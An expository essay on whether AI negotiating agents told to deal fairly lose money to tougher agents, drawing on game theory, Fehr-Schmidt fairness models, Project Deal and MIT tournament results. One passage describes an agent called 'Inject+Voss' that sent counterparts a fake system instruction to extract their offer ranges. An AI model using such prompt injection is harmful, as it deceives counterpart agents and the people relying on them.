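# When competition overrides people's wish for fair dealing in bargaining by AI agents

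## What is an AI agent asked to protect when it bargains for someone?

An AI negotiating agent is software, today usually built on a large language model, that bargains over prices and other terms for a person or firm. The vocabulary for describing these agents comes from the older practice of sending brokers, lawyers and purchasing managers to negotiate. The person or firm that sends the agent is the principal. The other side, which may be a human or another AI agent, is the counterpart. The mandate is what the principal tells the agent to seek, avoid and respect.

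A principal often wants more than a good price, such as terms that are fair to the other side or the counterpart's goodwill. These wishes can cost money when the counterpart bargains harder. A principal who sees the cost may make the agent tougher or replace it, and the original wishes may then be lost even though nobody decided that they no longer mattered. We can judge whether something has gone wrong only if we know what the agent was meant to protect.

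People already include such wishes in their instructions to AI agents. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees of the AI company let its Claude models trade their belongings in a week-long office market. One participant wanted to be "thought of as nice and not a haggler", because the other traders were coworkers. Another told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first" when buying.

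### One bargain in numbers

Suppose a shop wants its website rebuilt. The work is worth 100 to the shop and would cost a supplier 60. These are their reservation prices, the most the shop would pay and the least the supplier would accept. The difference of 40 is the surplus. At any price p between the two, the shop gains 100 − p and the supplier gains p − 60, so the price only determines how they split the surplus. If the talks end without a deal, which is called an impasse, both gain nothing.

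Reservation prices depend on outside options, which are what each side can do if the talks fail. If a rival offered the shop the same work for 90, the shop would refuse to pay this supplier more than 90. The surplus would shrink to 30, and the price that splits it evenly would fall from 80 to 75.

A mandate can turn these numbers into limits on what the agent may do alone. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested language models that bargain for simulated principals. Each model had a reservation value that it must never cross and a second threshold, more favorable to the principal, within which it could accept without asking. Between the two, it had to ask first. The shop's agent, for example, might accept any price up to 80 by itself, ask about prices from 80 to 100, and refuse anything higher.

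The reservation price is also worth keeping secret. Liu wrote a simple rule-based agent that captured an average of 70% of the surplus available to it. When Liu added one sentence in which the agent stated its principal's limit, its share fell to zero, because the scripted counterpart offered exactly that limit and held to it. Liu built this counterpart to be harsher than current language models, which often fail to exploit a limit they know. So an agent that wants to split the 40 evenly has to know both the 100 and the 60, but each side has good reason to hide its own number.

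### Why toughness pays in money

Suppose each side's agent can bargain in one of two ways. A fair agent aims for an even split. A tough agent opens with an extreme demand and concedes little and slowly, which doesn't require lying. Two fair agents settle at a price of 80 and earn 20 each. When a fair agent meets a tough one, the fair agent earns 12 and the tough one earns 28, so the price is 88 if the supplier's agent is the tough one and 72 if the shop's is. Two tough agents also split evenly when they agree, but they agree only 80% of the time, so each averages 0.8 × 20 = 16.

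| Shop's agent | Supplier's agent is fair | Supplier's agent is tough |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | shop 20, supplier 20 | shop 12, supplier 28 |
| Tough | shop 28, supplier 12 | shop 16, supplier 16 |

A tough agent earns the shop 28 instead of 20 when the supplier's agent is fair, and 16 instead of 12 when the supplier's agent is tough. The supplier faces the same comparison, so two principals who care only about money will both send tough agents and average 16 each, although two fair agents would have earned each of them 20. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best choice is the same whatever the other does, but both are worse off when both make that choice than when neither does.

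Value is lost only when the agents fail to reach a deal. A fair agent and a tough one still close every deal, so together they keep the full 40. Two tough agents lose an average of 8, or a fifth of the total.

The dilemma depends on how often tough agents agree with each other. If they closed a fraction q of their deals, each would average 20q, which beats the fair agent's 12 only if q is above 0.6. Below that, the best reply to a tough agent is to give in and take the 12, and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Stubbornness could easily push q that low. When Liu ran a rule-based agent that never conceded, the scripted counterpart walked away in 97% of scenarios. The payoffs in the table are only illustrative, so whether agents with fair mandates really earn less is an empirical question.

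### Fairness for its own sake

The table counts money only. A principal with a fairness preference also cares how the surplus is divided, and would care even if nobody ever found out. The standard way to write this down comes from the economists Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. For two parties, with x for one's own money payoff and y for the other's, utility is

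U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

The first term is one's own money. The second applies only when the other party comes out ahead (disadvantageous inequality), and α sets how much each unit of that gap hurts. The third applies only when one is ahead oneself (advantageous inequality), and β sets how much each unit of that gap hurts. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so β is never larger than α, and that β lies between 0 and 1. At β = 0.5, a person who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other party, because giving it narrows the gap by two dollars. They set no upper limit on α. Someone with α = 4 who is behind would give up a dollar to reduce the other party's money by 1.25 dollars.

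Much of the evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. In the studies that Fehr and Schmidt collected, roughly 60 to 80% of offers gave the responder between 40 and 50% of the money, and only about 3% gave less than 20%. Responders often rejected low offers. The pattern held even in an Indonesian experiment where the stake was about three months' income.

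Rejections are stronger evidence than offers that people care about fairness. A responder who refuses a small offer gives up money and gets only equality in return. A proposer who offers 45% may value fairness or may only fear a refusal. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a selfish proposer will make nearly the same offer as a fair-minded one if the responder dislikes getting the smaller share strongly enough.

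Put the table's payoffs through the formula and the dilemma changes:

| Own agent | Counterpart's agent is fair | Counterpart's agent is tough |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | 20 | 12 − 16α |
| Tough | 28 − 16β | 16 |

Exploiting a fair counterpart is attractive only if 28 − 16β is more than 20, which means β is below 0.5. A principal with a higher β doesn't want the agent to take any of a fair counterpart's half. If both principals have a higher β, the outcome is stable when both sides are fair and also when both are tough, so each principal's best choice depends on what they expect from the other.

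Against a tough counterpart, the formula has the opposite effect. A purely selfish principal prefers getting 16 to getting 12, and one who hates being behind prefers it more strongly. At α = 0.75, a deal that gives the principal 12 and the counterpart 28 has a utility of exactly zero, the same as impasse. With a higher α, the principal would rather the agent walked away. On this account, then, a principal who cares about fair division has no reason to want an agent that politely accepts unfair deals. A mandate only to "be nice" may secure gentle manners without fair results.

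The formula also assumes that an even split is fair. Fehr and Schmidt say that people judge fairness against a reference outcome, and they use the even split because laboratory subjects arrive as equals and get their roles at random, unlike a shop and a web designer. *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah, 2023) distinguishes three principles a person might have in mind when calling an outcome fair: equality, where both sides do comparably well; equity, where each gains in proportion to what it put in; and need, where the party in greater need gets more. Equality gives a price of 80 in the example, but a shop owner who knows that the designer is behind on the rent might think 90 fairer.

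The two sides may also mean different things by fairness. In a worked example by Jonker and colleagues, a well-off user offers a needier counterpart more than half. The counterpart is offended and insists on equality, and the user saves the deal by adding a paid side job. The agent also has to know y, the other side's payoff. The players in the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt analysed knew each other's payoffs, but the shop has never seen the supplier's 60.

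### Goodwill and reputation

People may also want a good relationship with this counterpart, or a good reputation among people they may bargain with later. To an observer, both wishes look like a wish for fairness, and they often accompany it.

In *What do people value when they negotiate?*, Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu asked 103 people (students, members of the public and professional negotiators) to recall one business and one personal negotiation and list everything that had mattered to them in each. The answers fell into 20 categories. Negotiation experts sorted the categories into piles, and a statistical analysis of the piles gave four groups: feelings about the terms, about oneself (saving face, doing the right thing), about the process (getting a hearing) and about the relationship. Participants mentioned the objective terms more often than any other factor, although half listed none.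 They did not rate the terms as more important than other factors. In business negotiations, the average ratings on a seven-point scale were 5.38 for the terms and 5.31 for everything else.

That last figure is probably too high for commercial bargaining. The questionnaire defined negotiation as any situation in which someone must communicate with another person to reach a goal, which includes many family arguments. People may also prefer to remember caring about more than money. Still, professional negotiators listed trust in 16.4% of their entries, compared with 4.7% for students and 1.6% for the public.

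Curhan and colleagues treat goodwill as valuable both in itself, as between friends or neighbours, and because a counterpart who feels well treated can be more willing to share information next time, or to negotiate again at all. In *The objective value of subjective value*, Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft (2010) followed negotiators through two rounds and found that those who felt better about the first earned more in the second, even after controlling for first-round earnings. Those feelings also predicted who wanted to face the same counterpart again, while first-round earnings did not.

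When a good relationship is valued as a means to future profit, its value can be counted in money along with the price. Suppose the shop will need one more job next year and a fair deal would again earn it 20. Bargaining hard today earns it 8 extra. If that makes the supplier more than 40 percentage points more likely to refuse next year's job, and the shop has no other supplier as good, the shop can expect to earn less over the two years than it would by dealing fairly. An agent with a purely financial mandate should then be fair to this supplier, provided someone has told it about next year's job.

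Reputation is also mostly a means, with the benefit spread over future counterparts. It can become an end too, since plenty of people would dislike being known for sharp practice even if they never lost a sale over it. The coworker who did not want to seem a haggler may have cared for either reason. He also spoke of helping colleagues take up hobbies, a separate motive that is closer to generosity than to fairness.

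One way to tell ends from means is to imagine a single deal with a stranger who will never come back and never tell anyone about it. Relationships and reputation then have no value as means, but a preference for fairness is unaffected. *Why social preferences matter* makes the same distinction for reciprocity, the habit of repaying kind or hostile acts. It counts reciprocity as a real preference only where a person repays without expecting any material gain, and separates it from the cooperation of people who expect to meet again. The distinction matters when someone adjusts an agent after learning that fair dealing brings in no repeat business. That is a good reason to give up fairness as a means, but a person who wanted it as an end has learned only what it costs.

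The agent isn't given any of these wishes by default. Liu lists five duties that anyone who acts for another owes to the principal under agency law: loyalty, obedience to the authority given, confidentiality, candour and diligence. Liu counts an agent as loyal if it stays within the principal's limit, so an agent that takes 12 of the 40 is as loyal as one that takes 28. The agent has a duty regarding the counterpart's share only if the principal includes it in the mandate.

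### Instruct, bargain, look, adjust

A principal who uses an agent more than once repeats a cycle. The principal gives a mandate, the agent bargains, and the principal sees some result, then either changes something before the next deal or leaves things as they are.

Project Deal shows the first three steps in practice. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what to buy and sell, at what prices and in what manner. The answers went into a system prompt, the standing text that guides a language model through a task. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging platform without asking the employees for approval. Afterwards the employees saw what they had bought and sold, but there was no second round in which they could have revised their instructions.

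For the fourth step, Jonker and colleagues propose a design, so far hypothetical, adapted from the way self-managing computer systems monitor, analyse, plan and execute. The agent records the bids and computes measures of fairness. The person and the agent discuss anything that looks wrong, and no change takes effect until the person agrees to it. The reasons go into a log. A principal doesn't have to take that much care, and could also complete the cycle by looking only at the price and rewriting one line of the mandate.

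The worry that losses will drive principals to toughen their agents assumes that agents follow the new instructions and that principals notice the losses, and both assumptions can fail. Liu had the simulated principal tighten its limit partway through the talks in 30% of situations, and 13% of the agreements that the models reached after the change satisfied only the old limit. Principals also may not see that they have lost. In two of its four parallel runs, Anthropic secretly gave some employees a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got 2.68 dollars more as a seller and paid 2.45 dollars less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was 12 dollars. Employees nonetheless rated the two models' deals as about equally fair, 4.06 for the weaker and 4.05 for the stronger on a scale where 4 is the fair middle. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred what the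 weaker one had got them. A person who sells one bicycle probably won't notice a loss that a firm might find by comparing hundreds of purchases.

A value the principal stated at the start can drop out of this cycle in three ways. The most direct is retuning, where the principal changes the agent's mandate or settings after seeing how it did. The shop owner who wrote "agree on something fair" sees a gain of 12 and writes "open at 65 and give ground slowly". Few experiments have observed people doing this, and it is debatable whether the second instruction reflects what the owner wanted all along or overrides it.

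An owner who replaces one agent, model or provider with another may paste in the old mandate word for word and still get different bargaining. Anthropic re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions in *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel in which employees' agents traded books. The choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. Book trades between colleagues are not a hard test, and the finding concerns outcomes in general, not fairness in particular. But it suggests that a principal who chooses a new model for its prices may also be choosing a different way of bargaining.

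The last way is that a provider changes the agent's default style, which is how it bargains when the principal gives no instruction about manner. Most short mandates leave much of the manner open. Suppose the shop owner wrote "be reasonable" and the agent used to take this to mean an opening offer of 75. After an update, it opens at 62. The mandate is the same, and the only visible difference is a somewhat better price.

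## Do agents told to deal fairly get worse deals?

The payoff table in the website example is based on the assumption that a tough agent takes 28 of the 40 from a fair one. If real agents don't bargain that way, principals have no losses to react to, and competition gives them no reason to abandon the values they stated. The assumption is hard to test because an agent can get a poor price for reasons unrelated to fairness, such as running on a weaker model than its counterpart or having a principal who asked for too little.

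### Aggressive instructions in Project Deal

In December 2025, Anthropic ran Project Deal, an experiment in its San Francisco office in which AI agents traded goods for 69 employees who had volunteered. It published the results the following April. Each volunteer had $100 to spend, and together they listed more than 500 items. Anthropic ran four parallel markets with the same people, goods and instructions. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only the deals from one of the all-Opus markets were real. Agents in that market struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then met to swap the goods.

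To find out whether instructions mattered, Anthropic had Claude read the intake interviews and mark which participants had asked for aggressive bargaining. The table below compares the estimated effect of these instructions with the effect of having the stronger model. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

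| Outcome | Aggressive instructions | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an item sells | +5.2 points (p = 0.43) | +6.6 points (p = 0.057) |
| Price received as seller | +$0.95 (p = 0.275) | +$2.68 (p = 0.030) |
| Price paid as buyer | +$0.56 (p = 0.778) | −$2.45 (p = 0.015) |

Before any adjustment, items from aggressive sellers sold for about 6 dollars more. But those sellers had set asking prices about 26 dollars higher on average, and once Anthropic adjusted for this, the gap shrank to the 95 cents in the table. Anthropic detected no savings for aggressive buyers.

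At face value, then, the participant who wanted to be "thought of as nice" lost no money by it. I would not rely on that much, for several reasons to do with how the comparison works.

Anthropic assigned the models at random, but the participants chose their own instructions, and people who ask for hard bargaining may differ from their colleagues in what they own and want. The estimates are also imprecise. The p-value for buyers implies a margin of error of nearly 4 dollars either way, about a third of the median price. The data are therefore consistent with aggressive buyers saving as much as the stronger model saved, or paying several dollars extra.

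The comparison group includes everyone who didn't ask for aggression, even people who said nothing about how their agent should bargain, so it isn't a group of agents told to deal fairly. The counterparts were also unusually easy to bargain with. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered and were spending money the company had given them, and Anthropic acknowledges that it did not make the market especially competitive. If few agents were tough, a fair agent would rarely have faced the situation in which it earns only 12.

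Anthropic rejects the explanation that the agents ignored their instructions. A participant called Rowan had asked for the voice of an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and his agent used it in listing after listing. This shows that the agents could follow a request about style, but it is weaker evidence that they could follow one about concessions, since an agent can talk like a cowboy and still concede as quickly as usual. Anthropic notes a tension with work by Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies do affect how their agents perform.

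### The asking price

The 6 dollars that disappeared after adjusting for asking price could have two explanations. The aggressive sellers may have owned better things, in which case their higher asking prices have nothing to do with toughness. Or the prices may reflect the sellers' attitudes, since people who want to bargain hard often start by asking for more, and people who want to be fair may name a modest price. In that case, the adjustment removes one of the main ways in which a principal's attitude affects the result. Project Deal can't separate these two explanations.

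One of the trades that Anthropic published shows how much an opening price can matter. The seller's agent offered a folding bike for about 75 dollars, and Rowan's agent proposed 55. The seller's agent then suggested splitting the difference, and they settled at 65. Both agents were friendly throughout. But splitting the gap between two offers isn't the same as splitting the surplus, even though it sounds fair.

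Suppose that in the website example the supplier's agent opens at 100 and the shop's agent, wanting to be reasonable, opens at 76. If they split the difference, the price is 88 and the shop gains 12. If the shop's agent had opened at 60, splitting the difference would have given a price of 80 and a gain of 20, so the higher opening offer cost the shop 8. The first result matches the payoff table's entry for a fair agent against a tough one, even though neither agent was rude or stubborn and both agreed to an even compromise.

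The shop owner may not need a tough agent to avoid the loss, even though extreme opening demands are part of tough bargaining. An agent could open at 60 and still aim for 80, or it could open at 76 and refuse to treat the midpoint between two offers as a fair price. Either approach would fit the owner's preference for fairness. But the agent doesn't know the supplier's limit, so it can't be sure where 80 lies on the scale.

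### Weaker models and looser limits

The evidence in Project Deal for an effect of the model is stronger, because the models were assigned at random. People with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. When the same item sold in both mixed markets, once through each model, Opus got $3.64 more on average. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 through Opus and $35 through Haiku. Opus had asked for $60, and several buyers bid the price up. Haiku had asked for $40 and then came down, so in this case the lower asking price came from the weaker model.

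When an Opus seller met a Haiku buyer, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 when Opus was on both sides. That gap overstates the effect if the pairs traded different goods, and Anthropic cautions that even its item-by-item estimates may be too high if Opus was better at finding good opportunities. Nobody had asked the Haiku agents to be kinder. Their principals lost money without getting any extra fairness in return, and apparently didn't notice.

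Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, measured a similar gap in simulated consumer markets. They collected retail prices and estimated wholesale costs for 100 real products (electronics, vehicles and real estate), then had nine language models bargain over a sample of 50. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a budget. Both were told to get the best price they could, so differences in fairness instructions can't explain the results.

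To measure how much a weak model costs its user, they used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and three others as weak ones, and compared 39 cases in which every pairing had reached a deal. With a weak seller and a strong buyer, the seller received 9.5% less on average than when both sides had the strong model, and 14% less in the worst pairing. With a weak buyer and a strong seller, the buyer paid 1 to 2% more. These figures cover only completed deals, so they exclude anything either side lost when talks failed. The models are also old, especially GPT-3.5.

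The spending limit set by the principal also affected the deal. Zhu and colleagues gave each buyer's agent one of five budgets, from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price. Agents with generous budgets tended to accept the first price within them, and the average discount varied by nearly nine percentage points across the budgets. Some agents revealed their budget when the seller asked, and then paid more than the retail price. So a shop owner who writes "you can go up to 100" may pay more than one who writes "you can go up to 85", even though neither instruction mentions fairness.

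Zhu and colleagues found that larger versions of one model family, Qwen2.5, got better prices in both roles. But *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistent link between size and bargaining performance across models, although larger Gemini models did better.

Part of the explanation may be that models from different companies divide the surplus differently, even under the same instructions. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract with nine models from three providers. Among models from the same provider, the more capable ones usually took a larger share of the surplus. When the weaker GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5.2 as the buyer against the same seller, the buyer's share fell from 37.9% to 35.2%. This pattern did not hold across providers. Alibaba's strongest Qwen model was highly capable by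 their measures, yet it kept only 27% when it sold to other providers' best models. A firm using it to sell could easily blame an instruction to deal fairly for a loss that another provider's model would have avoided.

### Warm and dominant agents in the MIT competition

Isolating the effect of instructions requires keeping the model fixed. Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues did this in a competition they ran from MIT in February 2025, where every agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small model OpenAI had released in 2024. Contestants from more than 40 countries each wrote a prompt for a negotiating agent, practised with it, and entered it in a round-robin tournament of more than 180,000 negotiations. The agents bargained over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer.

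The researchers scored the agents on the value they claimed for themselves, the value they created jointly with the counterpart, the impression they left on the counterpart, and how few messages they needed. In the chair negotiation, the value claimed was the gap between the agreed price and the agent's best alternative, and an impasse scored zero. In negotiations over several issues, an agent could earn up to 3,500 points, and an impasse was worth 500. An agent that got very good terms in a few deals and reached no deal in the rest could therefore finish below one that regularly got ordinary terms.

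The analysis centred on two traits from social psychology, warmth and dominance. Warmth means being friendly, sociable and sympathetic, and trying to understand the other side's needs without judging them. Dominance roughly means pressing assertively for one's own side. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), warm agents consistently outperformed cold and ruthless ones. An agent called "The Art of the Deal" was instructed that "fairness or perception does not matter—only winning". Its counterparts routinely walked away, and it struggled to claim any value.

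Dominant agents were especially good at claiming value, but they also tended to have longer conversations, and longer conversations ended in impasse more often. Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, describes the same trade-off for aggressive agents, which sometimes got strong terms when they reached a deal but were more likely to end without one. Warmth alone was not enough, since an agent also had to press for its principal's interests.

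A warm agent can still bargain unfairly, so this result is not necessarily good news for fair dealing. One of the strong performers, "Therapist 2.0", had instructions to build rapport above everything else, and then to use what it learned to extract "every drop of value" from the deal. It was good at reaching agreements, claiming value and leaving counterparts satisfied. In terms of the earlier distinctions, the agent served the principal's interest in goodwill but ignored any wish for an even division, so a principal with a fairness preference would have no reason to like how it bargained.

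Another agent, "Inject+Voss", did well financially by openly unfair means. It sent its counterparts what looked like a system instruction, asking them to list their offers from opening to final and promising that it would not see the answers. Many language models follow instructions that appear in the text they read, so this trick, known as prompt injection, exposed the counterpart's position. The agent was among the best at claiming value but in the bottom 12% for the impression it left, which hurt its overall rank. The same parties did not meet again in the competition, so a bad impression could not reduce anyone's later earnings.

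These results are correlations between prompts and outcomes, so it is uncertain how far they show that warmth *causes* better deals. The contestants wrote their own prompts, and those who asked for empathy may also have written clearer limits, better preparation steps or a more sensible opening offer. The prize-winning agent, "NegoMate", worked through its objectives and walk-away point before each negotiation, which could help any agent, warm or cold. The scoring also gave contestants a reason to make their agents pleasant, which a purchasing department with a savings target might not have.

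In Walsh's article, Curhan adds the caveat that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however badly the other behaves. In the website example, a supplier with no other work lined up can't punish a ruthless shop by leaving, so the shop loses little by being rude, and a tough agent can get its 28.

### Changing only how the agent bargains

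Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which researchers assign the agents' manner instead of leaving it to contestants. In *Deal Me Maybe* (2026), five models bargained under instructions to show different emotions, while the economic limits stayed the same. Angry buyers rarely reached agreements, and happy buyers reached the most. Yet sellers' prices came down fastest in the angry conditions and slowest in the happy ones. Anger therefore seems to have moved prices more but produced fewer deals, which is the trade-off that the tournament suggested. Anger is not the same as toughness, though, since an agent can hold out for a good price while staying calm.

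Liang and Xu varied each side's patience, which is closer to that quiet persistence. In their game, a deal loses value with every round, and each side's discount factor sets how much of the value remains for it after a delay. Principals can choose what to tell the agent about the cost of waiting, though they can't choose the real cost. An agent told that delay costs little has less reason to settle quickly, whatever delay really costs the firm. The patience settings accounted for 90% of the variation their design could explain in how the surplus was divided.

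Instructions mattered far more here than they did in Project Deal. The two findings may be compatible, because "negotiate hard" leaves the agent to work out what to do, while a patience setting directly affects its calculation of whether to accept an offer. Both sides in Liang and Xu's game also knew each other's announced patience, so an agent could give way to a counterpart it knew would wait. If a shop privately tells its agent to be patient, the supplier's agent can't respond to that patience until it notices it. The best setting also differed by role and by model, so more patience didn't always help.

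Differences between models suggest the same thing, though the cause is less certain. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), OpenAI's o3 made extreme opening offers, then conceded enough to close, and got both a high share of the surplus and a high deal rate. Gemini-2.5-Pro conceded slowly as a seller and captured 72.6% of the surplus. Its deal rate was the lowest of any seller, but still 91.7%. Even if the 72.6% counts only completed deals, it got about 67% of all the surplus on offer (72.6% × 91.7%). Gemini-2.5-Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and got only 24.3%.

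### How many deals a tough agent can afford to lose

Whether toughness earns more than fairness depends on how often talks end in impasse. In the payoff table, two tough agents get 20 each when they agree, and a fair agent facing a tough one gets 12. Against a tough counterpart, toughness therefore earns more only if two tough agents reach agreement in more than 60% of their negotiations. The table assumed that a fair agent always accepts the 12 a tough agent leaves it. If it accepts only a fraction r of the time, the tough agent averages 28r, while a fair agent in its place would earn 20, so toughness earns more against a fair counterpart only if r is above about 71%.

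The 60% figure depends on its assumptions. If tough agents demanded less, leaving a fair agent with 16 instead of 12, two tough agents would have to agree more than 80% of the time for toughness to be worth it. If a fair agent still got 12 from each deal with a tough one but failed to reach a deal in a fifth of cases, it would average 9.6, and the threshold would fall to 48%.

A principal's dislike of unequal deals also affects which agent is better. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a principal who gives being behind a weight of α = 0.25 values the 12-to-28 split at 8 rather than 12. A tough agent is then better for that principal whenever two tough agents agree more than 40% of the time. People who care about equality will therefore accept more failed deals to avoid an unfair one, so a principal who switches to a tougher agent may still care about fairness.

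Liang and Xu's agents reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations, and the 91.7% for Gemini-2.5-Pro is also far above the 60% threshold. But that threshold applies to pairs in which both agents were told to be tough, and neither figure isolates those pairs. Language models with ordinary instructions tend to reach agreement, and two told to be tough might fail much more often. The deal rates that Zhu and colleagues report are harder to use here, because in some of their settings the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost, so refusing was the right decision.

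The bad results for toughness come from more extreme behaviour. Liu's agent that never conceded lost nearly every deal, "The Art of the Deal" drove its counterparts away, and angry buyers seldom agreed on anything. An agent that opens high and then concedes avoids much of this. A refused offer also doesn't have to end the talks. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), purpose-built statistical agents made aggressive proposals that the other players often rejected, yet they earned more than either humans or language models. These games had several players and repeated chances to trade, so a refusal did less harm than it would in a single two-party negotiation.

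I think controlled toughness probably earns more than fairness when the counterpart is keen to close, but hostile or immovable bargaining often doesn't. Agents that concede slowly seem to be well above the 60% line, so the prisoner's dilemma in the table is a realistic worry. The evidence is indirect, because none of these experiments compared agents told to divide the surplus fairly with otherwise identical agents told to be tough.

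### When fairness itself costs money

Some of the loss from dealing fairly follows from simple arithmetic. If two parties are dividing 40 and the counterpart would have accepted 12, an agent that stops at an even split earns its principal 20 instead of 28. A principal with a strong preference for fairness meant to give up that 8, so the loss doesn't show that the agent did anything wrong.

The loss to a tough counterpart, where the principal hoped for 20 and gets 12, is more likely to cause trouble. Fairness caused that loss only if the agent conceded because of its mandate, for instance by treating an extreme demand as an honest starting point and meeting it halfway. If the agent opened too modestly because its principal had named a modest price, a better opening offer may recover the money. If it ran on a weaker model, or one that habitually sells for too little, a tougher mandate may not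 recover most of the loss. And if the shop told its agent that it could spend 100, the agent may have overpaid because it saw no need to keep bargaining.

A principal could tell these causes apart by changing only the instruction about fairness, keeping the model, opening price and spending limit the same, and recording lost deals as well as prices. This would take many negotiations. Even with 782 completed sales across its four markets, Anthropic could not estimate the value of aggressive buying to within a few dollars.

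## What do people ask of their agents at the start?

Competition can override a wish for fair dealing only if people had that wish and included it in their agents' instructions. The friendly instructions in Project Deal came from people trading with their own colleagues, so they are weak evidence of what people want when dealing with strangers. Laboratory experiments offer a better test because researchers can have some people act for themselves and others act through an agent in the same task, before anyone has lost money to a tough bargainer.

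### Offers and refusals through an agent

The fullest comparison is *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018), which reports four experiments on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. In the first three, participants set an offer or a rule on a screen and the agent carried it out exactly, so those results show what people asked for, without any interpretation by the machine. The counterparts were scripts, but participants believed they were dealing with other people or those people's agents.

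The first three experiments used the ultimatum game and a variant called the impunity game. In the impunity game, a responder who refuses an offer gets nothing, but the proposer still keeps their own share, so a selfish proposer has no reason to offer anything. The fourth experiment used a negotiation over several issues.

| Experiment | What the researchers measured | Acting directly | Through an agent |
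|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (197 proposers) | Average offer, out of 20 tickets | 6.39 | 7.22 |
| 2 (198 responders) | Unfair offers accepted | 62% | 39% |
| 3 (300 responders) | Unfair offers accepted | 60% | 45% |
| 4 (96 negotiators) | Talks that ended in agreement | 44% | 23% |
| 4 (same people) | Last demand, out of 760 points | 307 | 484 |

The tickets in the first experiment were entries in a lottery for $30. People who programmed an agent offered more of them, raising the average offer from 32% of the tickets to 36%, so the typical principal still did not ask for an even split. In the website example, this would mean leaving the other side 14.40 of the 40 instead of 12.80. The effect was small (p = 0.043, partial eta squared = 0.021). Acting through an agent explained about 2% of the variation that the other factors left over.

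In the impunity game, where nobody could punish people for keeping everything, offers averaged 5.34 tickets, compared with 8.27 in the ultimatum game. People still gave away more than a quarter of their tickets, which fear of refusal can't explain. This is fairly good evidence that many principals start out with some preference for fairness, though a weaker one than ultimatum offers suggest.

In the same experiment, people were less generous *towards* agents. They offered 7.27 tickets to a human and 6.34 to an agent acting for another participant. If the two effects are additive, they nearly cancel when both sides use agents, and the offer is about what one person would make directly to another.

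Agents made a bigger difference to refusals. In the second experiment, the scripted proposer offered only 2 or 3 of the 20 tickets, and people who had programmed an agent were much less likely to accept (partial eta squared 0.088). Some of these refusals are hard to explain as a wish for equality. In the impunity game, a responder who refuses 2 tickets gets nothing while the proposer still keeps 18, so the gap widens. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, nobody should refuse such an offer, but about a third of responders did. They may have wanted to protest or to stick to a rule about what they would tolerate. A principal who tells an agent to turn down insulting offers may have the same motives, even when refusing worsens both the price and the inequality.

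### Deciding before the offer arrives

De Melo, Marsella and Gratch had considered the opposite prediction, that people would program agents to be less fair because an agent puts distance between them and the counterpart. Participants who programmed an agent did feel further from the counterpart than those who acted directly (3.20 compared with 2.70 on a seven-point scale), but they still refused unfair offers more often.

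According to the researchers, this happens because programming forces people to plan. Someone who writes rules for an agent has to decide how to respond to every possible offer, not just the one in front of them, and needs some principle to keep the answers consistent. A social norm such as "split it evenly" provides one. Economists use a similar procedure without agents, called the strategy method, in which players state in advance how they would respond to each possible move. Earlier studies found that it often raises both offers and refusals in the ultimatum game.

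The third experiment tested this explanation by adding a group who decided in advance how to answer each of the 21 possible offers, from 0 to 20 tickets, without any mention of an agent. They accepted 46% of the unfair offers, compared with 45% for people who programmed agents and 60% for people who responded on the spot. Planning ahead was therefore enough to produce the effect.

That experiment tested only responders, however. A proposer chooses one offer whether acting directly or through an agent, so it is less clear which cases a proposer has to make consistent. A less flattering explanation for the refusals is that people may be more principled when the loss is hypothetical. Someone who rejects a low offer in advance may never receive one, while someone who rejects an offer on the screen gives up real tickets.

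Both explanations matter for agents built on language models. A shop owner who writes "get me a good price, but be fair" has not had to think about any particular offer, so the planning that made people fairer in the laboratory may never happen. An owner who revises the mandate after a bad deal is reacting to one result, more like the people who answered on the spot.

### Cars, shared targets and second chances

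After studying how people divide money, the same team studied how they share the burden of a common good in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2019). The research involved 1,225 volunteers, according to USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019). Participants chose between running a car's air conditioning for their own comfort and leaving it off for the sake of the environment. They programmed self-driving cars to act more cooperatively than they themselves acted when they imagined driving. The researchers attributed this to immediate selfish rewards standing out less when a person decides in advance.

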